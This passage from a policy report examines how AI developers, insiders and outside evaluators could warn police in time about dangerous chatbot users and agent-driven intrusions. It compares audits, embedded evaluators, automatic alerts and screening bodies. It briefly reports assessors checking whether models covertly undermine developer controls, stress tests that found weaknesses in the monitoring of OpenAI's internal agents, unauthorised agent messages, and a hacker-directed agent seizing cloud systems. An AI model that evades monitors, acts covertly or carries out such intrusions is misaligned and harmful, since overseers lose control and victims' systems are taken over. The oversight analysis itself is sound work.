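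No statute requires OpenAI to keep the promises it made to the Canadian government after the shooting, and the company could change them. The promises were also general. A Canadian law that required reporting would need to specify how much evidence requires a report, how quickly a company must send it, and whether a company is liable for a mistake made in good faith.

### What employees may disclose

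If a company decides against a warning, an employee who disagrees could report the problem outside the company. SB 53 protects some employees who do. It bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

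The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains similar protections and, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act. In Europe, signatories of the Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against people who tell the authorities about systemic risks from their models. Kodama and Chen note that employees with contracts under EU law were due to gain enforceable protection in August 2026.

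These laws address dangers created by companies, so they do little for an employee worried about one dangerous user. Suppose a reviewer in San Francisco reads a user's plan to shoot his colleagues. Her manager decides not to refer the case to the police, so she phones the police in the user's town herself. SB 53 probably doesn't protect her. Reviewing violent conversations may not make her a covered employee. The danger comes from the user more than from the company's activities, and it falls far below the act's threshold of 50 victims. The act also doesn't protect disclosures to local police.

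An older California law might help. It protects all employees in the state who tell a government or law enforcement agency about what they reasonably believe is a violation of a statute. The wording that Kodama and Chen quote doesn't require the employer to be the one breaking the law, so the reviewer could argue that it also covers reporting a user's crime. In the Florida case, police arrested the woman for making written threats, so a message to a chatbot can lead to a criminal charge. But a plan that someone describes only to a chatbot may not be a crime yet, in which case the reviewer would have no violation to report.

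She would also have to consider her confidentiality agreement. Such agreements commonly forbid staff to share non-public information, and users' conversations are among the most sensitive information a developer holds. SB 53 overrides an agreement only where it would block a disclosure the law protects. The emergency exception in federal law may not help her either, because it lets the company disclose messages and she would be acting against the company's decision. Kodama and Chen advise employees to see a lawyer before making a disclosure, which is sensible but could use up much of the short time available for a warning.

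Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. That may be fast enough for a complaint about careless testing, but if a report concerns a user who might attack next week, a director could read it long after the attack.

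The protections grew out of a dispute about secrecy in May 2024, when OpenAI was criticised for exit agreements that could cost departing staff their vested shares if they disparaged the company. OpenAI said it would drop those terms. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to let staff criticise them, to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. SB 53 later made the internal channel a legal requirement and protected reports to some authorities, but it does not specifically protect staff who go to the press.

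### How long disclosures have taken

Known disclosures by insiders have been slow. OpenAI's staff debated the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025, and the Wall Street Journal reported the debate on 20 February 2026, at least 235 days later and ten days after the shooting. In another case, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. Executives told employees that April, but the public didn't learn of it until The New York Times reported it from unnamed sources in July 2024, about 15 months later. The breach exposed discussions of the company's technology but apparently no customer data, so this delay probably endangered fewer people than the first.

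These are only the cases that became public. In others, employees may have privately persuaded their companies to call the police, and leaving those cases out would make insiders look slower than they are. There may also be unknown cases that employees kept quiet about.

A faster leak to the press might not have protected anyone in Tumbler Ridge. A journalist who learned of the dispute in July 2025 could have written about OpenAI's threshold, and public pressure might have led the company to change it and review old cases. But a responsible newspaper would have been very unlikely to name a teenager who had committed no known crime, and it couldn't have removed guns from her home. The police could have acted on her name immediately, but the staff who wanted to give it to them had no clear legal protection for doing so on their own.

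## Which access arrangements would make warnings timely?

Outsiders could also look at a developer's records or help decide whether it warns the police. An auditor could inspect the company every few months, or an outside evaluator could work inside it. Software could send alerts straight to an authority. An independent body could screen the cases a company refuses to refer, and developers could warn each other about users they have banned.

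Outside evaluators have started working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the published terms, their work covers the companies' models and safety practices and doesn't include looking for dangerous users.

### Periodic audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify leading developers' safety and security claims, using deep access to non-public information. The audits would cover intentional misuse, model misbehavior, data theft and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would look at governance records and interview staff, so an auditor could in principle read the file on a refused referral and ask the reviewer about it.

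The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors rely heavily on information from the company at the lower levels, but take less on trust and examine more of the organisation at the higher ones. An AAL-4 audit could rule out any significant deception. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet.

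Suppose a company tells its auditor that it chose not to refer 300 worrying cases to the police last quarter, and hands over 20 of the files. An auditor who relies on the company reads those 20. One with more access checks that there really were 300 and picks her own sample. She can be more confident in her conclusions, but she won't necessarily reach them sooner, and might only establish in October that the company should have called the police in June.

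If an auditor visits every 90 days and a case can arise on any day in between, the case waits up to 90 days for her, or 45 on average. The audit itself then takes time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. The review found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 113 days earlier, had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low. That gap is only a rough guide to how long an audit of misuse would take, because the review was about AI that speeds up AI research, and METR may have told Anthropic its view much earlier.

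Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They would combine periodic reviews of slow-moving things, such as safety culture, with automated monitoring, and would add extra reviews after major events such as new releases and serious incidents. It would be useful to count a refusal to refer a case that staff wanted to refer as one of these events, because the auditor would then hear about it at once, without the 45-day wait.

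They also suggest ways to protect secrets. Part of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or AI tools could summarise what is too sensitive to share. On-site reading should work well for users' chats, if the agreement lets the auditor warn someone outside the company. Summaries are riskier because they may leave out a threat made in a single sentence of a long conversation.

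### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems or records. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

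The terms discussed in the negotiations that followed were less generous. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Anthropic was the first developer to give an outside evaluator employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work under this arrangement. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions,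 which METR may question in public.

METR's staff can study how Claude behaves and how Anthropic assesses risk, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. This means they can't read the messages of a user who threatens a school. It isn't clear whether "customer data" includes reviewers' notes and decisions about users. If METR could read those with quotations from users' messages removed, it could at least check how long Anthropic takes to decide and what reasons it gives.

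OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Bad behaviour by models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and how well monitoring works |
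| Transluce | What OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour measure and miss |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

The embedded assessments are mostly short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation: saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and discussions with staff. The list doesn't include ban files or referral decisions. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use.

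Several researchers think this falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and OpenAI for doing this voluntarily, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

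These limits would matter even more if the programme ever covered misuse. The staff who debated the Tumbler Ridge decision in 2025 knew the most about it. If one of them wanted to tell an outside assessor about a similar case under Apollo's terms, OpenAI might have to hear of it first. If staff complained about the decision only on Slack, the assessors wouldn't see it.

For now, embedded evaluators are more likely to catch unauthorised agent actions. Apollo will check whether models have tried to undermine OpenAI's controls during internal use, and METR will read monitoring records. An outsider might have escalated the unauthorised messages that an OpenAI team saw weeks before the Hugging Face attack. But METR's first assessment covers only one training run, so it could miss a similar warning sign elsewhere in the company.

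Evaluators also need time to read what they get. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit were given two days at OpenAI, later extended to six. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Three people asked to search millions of users' conversations would have to rely on software even more heavily.

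### Alerts, screeners and shared threat data

With automatic alerts, a developer's software would send flagged chats to a police unit or regulator without waiting for staff. This would remove the company's decision about whether to report, which is where the Tumbler Ridge warning stopped, but also the review that weeds out false alarms. The nearest existing system is the CyberTipline, for reporting images of child abuse. If courts treated unreviewed chats like unviewed CyberTipline files, police could receive an alert instantly but then need a warrant to read the chat.

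Police might also receive more alerts than they can read. In the earlier invented example, a developer's software flagged 12,900 users a year, or about 35 a day. A police desk that can read 50 alerts a day would keep up. If the software wrongly flagged ten times as many harmless users, the desk would receive 331 alerts a day and fall behind by 281. After 30 days it would have 8,430 unread alerts, which is 169 days of work. If the desk read them in order, a new alert would wait over five months, far longer than a slow company would take to decide. The desk could read the most alarming alerts first, but only if the software can identify them.

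An independent screening body would avoid much of this by reading far fewer cases. Its staff, trained in assessing threats, would receive the cases that worried a company's reviewers but that the company refused to refer to the police, and could then contact the police themselves. No such body seems to exist for AI developers. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children passes companies' reports to police, but it receives only the reports that companies choose to make, so a similar centre for violent threats would never have received the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account.

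The number of dangerous users the body finds depends heavily on which cases it reads. In the same invented example, reviewers dismissed 11,580 flagged users, 180 of whom were dangerous. A random 500 of these cases would include about eight dangerous users. If the body instead read 500 cases in which a reviewer had recorded serious concern, and reviewers had recorded such concern about half of the dangerous users, it would see 90. Nobody knows how reliably reviewers' concerns identify dangerous users, but in the Tumbler Ridge case, some staff reportedly wanted to tell the police and turned out to be right.

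Developers already share some threat data. OpenAI's tip about a banned user led Anthropic to the operation in Kenya, and Anthropic told other AI companies about the chikungunya platform. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of frontier AI. The agreement's usefulness for warnings depends on how quickly members share information and whether they include information about individual users.

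Sharing information between developers works better against hacking than against planned violence. A list of hostile internet addresses or a description of a new technique can protect another company without naming anyone. To warn another developer about a possible gunman, a company would have to share something that identifies him. If the company had mistaken a novelist for a gunman, the novelist could lose access to every major chatbot at once and never learn why.

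| Arrangement | Who reads what, and how often | Who must act | Cost in privacy and security | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic audit | Auditors read policies, decisions and a sample of cases every few months | The company | Low, if they read on site | For some risk reports, but apparently not for refused referrals |
| Embedded evaluators | Assessors read internal systems and records throughout their stay | The company | Moderate, because outsiders have lasting access | Yes, but not for finding dangerous users |
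| Automatic alerts | Police or a regulator read every flagged chat as it arrives | The police, or the developer in a hacking case | High, because most of the people flagged are harmless | Apparently not for threats of violence |
| Screening body | Threat specialists read refused cases daily | The body, then the police | Moderate, because a few very private chats reach new readers | Apparently not |
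| Threat sharing | Other developers' security staff read technical data and details of banned users as they arrive | The other developers | Low for technical data, high for names | Yes, to some extent |

### A planner with four months

A man sends his first threatening messages on day 0 and will attack on day 120. As in the earlier timing example, the company takes ten days to detect the messages, review them and decide what to do. It closes his account but doesn't tell the police. If someone later decides to warn the police, disclosure and the police response take eight days in total, one for disclosure and seven for the response.

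The table assumes that an audit takes 20 days once it begins, that an embedded evaluator reads all refusals once a week and needs two days for this one, and that the company takes five days to reconsider.

| Arrangement | Days | Police act on |
|---|---|---|
| Audit every 90 days | 10 + 45 waiting + 20 audit + 5 new decision + 8 | Day 88 on average, day 133 at worst |
| Embedded evaluator | 10 + 3.5 waiting + 2 reading + 5 new decision + 8 | Day 28 or 29 on average, day 32 at worst |
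| Automatic alert | 2 detection + 3 reading by police + 7 response | Day 12 |
| Screening body with a five-day deadline | 10 + 5 + 8 | Day 23 |
| Threat sharing, if he joins another service on day 40 | 40 + 10 + 8 | Day 58 |

All five are in time on average, but the audit comes too late if the case has to wait 77 days or more, which happens about one time in seven. The auditor also has to pick his file, and if she reads one in ten refused cases, the chance that she reads his in time is only about 9%. An audit therefore probably wouldn't save this man's victims. It would mainly help in later cases, because the auditor might persuade the company to change the rule that led to the refusal. For example, an auditor at OpenAI in September 2025 could have asked why a threat had to be imminent before anyone told the police.

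The audit and the embedded evaluator also depend on the company changing its mind. If it refuses again, the evaluator's speed makes no difference. The screening body can act without the company's agreement, which is a better reason to prefer it than the five or six days it saves.

The automatic alert is fastest if the police have no backlog and can lawfully read the chat. Threat sharing helps only if the man moves to another developer that recognises him and takes him more seriously than the first one did.

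### An intrusion that takes three hours

A hacker uses a stolen API key to direct an AI agent. Starting with one stolen login token, the agent takes full control of a victim's cloud systems in three hours, as happened in one of the ShinyHunters attacks. To prevent this, the developer has to suspend the key or the victim has to cancel the token.

An audit every 90 days would delay warnings by an average of 45 days, or 1,080 hours, which is 360 times the length of the attack. An embedded evaluator who read the records weekly would delay them by an average of 84 hours. An evaluator who watched live alerts for 40 hours a week would be at the desk for only 24% of attacks (40 ÷ 168), and fewer if the hackers worked at night. The screening body's five days would also be far too long, and its review is unnecessary because suspending a hacker's access doesn't require a second opinion.

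An automatic alert to an authority could just about work:

10 minutes to detect + 30 to read + 60 to reach the right person + 30 for that person to act = 130 minutes

That leaves 50 minutes, provided someone is on duty at all hours and knows whom to call. But the developer could do the same job faster. If its own on-call employee needed 20 minutes to read the alert and five to suspend the key, the attack would end after 35 minutes.

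Threat sharing can protect the first victim only if another developer has already seen the hacker or the technique, but it can do much more for later victims. In the campaign against about 30 AI companies, at one attack every 3.2 hours, a warning that reached every company six hours after the first attack would have come too late for two of them. The other 28 or so would have received it before they were attacked, though they would still have had to act on it.

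For fast intrusions, someone at the developer needs permission to act before investigating. Suspending an API key by mistake can do real harm, for example if a hospital's booking system depends on it. The developer could reduce this risk by blocking only the agent's connections to other networks and leaving ordinary conversations running until a person has reviewed the activity.

### What matters more than how much someone can read

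In the planner's case, a screening body that saw only refused files would have given warning sooner than an embedded evaluator with access to every record. The timing of a warning often depends more on how the company handles a case and whom it can tell than on how much an outsider can read.

Every case should have one named person who must decide it, with a deputy for nights and holidays. Each step should have a deadline, set in days for a suspected gunman and in minutes for a stolen key. A missed deadline should trigger an automatic next step, because otherwise a case can stall when a manager is busy. For example, if nobody has decided a case after five days, the system could send it to a second reviewer.

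Anyone who refuses a referral should write down why, and someone who doesn't report to that person should review the refusal. The reason might be that the user gave no date, or that the messages read like fiction. If the criteria later change, the company could search the written reasons for every case marked "not imminent" and re-examine those refusals more easily. If each review took two hours, 500 a year would take 1,000 hours, or only about half of one full-time job.

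A refusal should also stop the company from deleting the flagged messages and related ones from the same account. In the planner's example, the average audit begins on day 55, when his first messages would already be gone from a 30-day log. The company could seal the saved messages so that only people working on the case can open them.

The warning has to go to someone able to act on it, such as a police unit in the user's country that can visit and check for guns. Companies should set up these contacts in advance and check that someone answers the phone at weekends.

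Finally, the police should tell the company what they found. It would be enough to report whether the person was dangerous, needed help, posed no apparent danger or couldn't be found, without sharing details of the investigation. Reviewers could then learn from their mistakes, and the company could estimate the precision of its referrals.

Access still matters in disputed cases. Anyone giving a second opinion needs to read the original conversation, because a summary by the person who refused the referral may leave out the line that worried the other reviewers. This requires access to only a few hundred conversations, far fewer than an employee able to search every chat could see.

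### Testing a warning system

An outside tester could plant cases by opening 40 accounts and writing conversations on them over several weeks. On twenty accounts, the tester would describe attacks that should lead to a referral. On the other twenty, the tester would pose as novelists, angry employees and other harmless people. Only a few senior people at the company would know about the test. Any referral would go to a police officer who had agreed to take part, so that no police unit would waste time on an invented suspect.

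The test would measure how often the company misses a threat, how often it reports a harmless person and how long each step takes. A good result could overstate how well the company detects real threats. A company that misses one threat in seven would still have about a 5% chance of catching all twenty invented threats. Invented threats may also be easier to recognise than real ones, especially if the tester writes them all in a similar style.

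OpenAI has allowed something similar for its own agents. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks stress-testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misbehaviour and found several new vulnerabilities. This suggests that even a short test can find weaknesses the company has missed. OpenAI could let outsiders run similar tests of how it handles users' threats.

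To check the response to intrusions, a tester could use a mock stolen key to attack a practice network at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and count the minutes until someone suspends the key.

Companies could also publish the median time from flag to decision and from decision to contact with the police. But medians can hide serious delays. If ten referrals took 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 40 and 90 days, the median would be two days, although two of the ten took over a month. Companies should therefore also publish their slowest times, the number of cases they decided not to refer, and how long those decisions took. Otherwise a company could look quick because it referred only the easy cases, and decisions like the one in June 2025 on the Tumbler Ridge attacker would not appear in its figures.

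The time it takes to flag a threat also matters. If a company's software took three weeks to flag a threat and its staff then phoned the police within an hour, its published response times would be excellent, but the warning might still come too late.

### Objections

Privacy is the most obvious objection. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend, and most of these arrangements could expose some of those conversations to new readers. A screening body can limit the damage by reading only refused cases and seeing names only after it decides that a warning is justified. If it read 500 cases from a developer with 1.2 billion users, it would see the chats of one user in 2.4 million. Automatic alerts can't be defended this way, because they would send the police thousands of harmless people's chats. A government might also later ask a body set up to prevent shootings to look for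 political protesters. Limiting the number of cases wouldn't prevent that, so a law would have to restrict what the body may look for.

Reuters reports that AI companies fear embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. The companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. To prevent leaks, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps it even from others inside METR.

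Trade secrecy should be less of a problem for warnings about misuse, where the obstacle is users' privacy. A user's threat to shoot his colleagues contains nothing that would help a rival build a better model, so a company may find it easier to show outsiders the referrals it declined to make than its training methods.

A dispute over METR's work at Anthropic shows how much companies care about such secrets. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details could help others develop AI faster. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also says this assessment was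 separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised. His argument is reasonable for research methods, but it wouldn't justify hiding how many days a company takes to warn the police.

Giving more people access to the chats also gives attackers more targets. Blackmailers would value a collection of the most alarming chats from several companies, and a plotter might want to find out whether his name was in it. It would probably be best to keep the chats on each developer's servers and have the screening body read them there. Those servers aren't perfectly safe, as the 2023 break-in at OpenAI's internal messaging system suggests, but this arrangement would avoid creating a second copy that could be stolen.

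The hardest objection to answer is that evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors, and OpenAI has agreed different terms with each. Mother Jones considers this incompatible with real independence. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, directly for its evaluation work. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing significant business ties of this kind. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

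Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit work and the industry. They also want standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce. These organisations could gain work if companies adopted the paper's proposals, but the safeguards would restrict them too.

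A screening body's funding would be especially important. If a single developer paid for it, that developer could cut the funding after an unwelcome call to the police. If developers paid a fee for each case the body referred, it would have a reason to refer too many. A fixed yearly levy on all large developers would avoid both problems.
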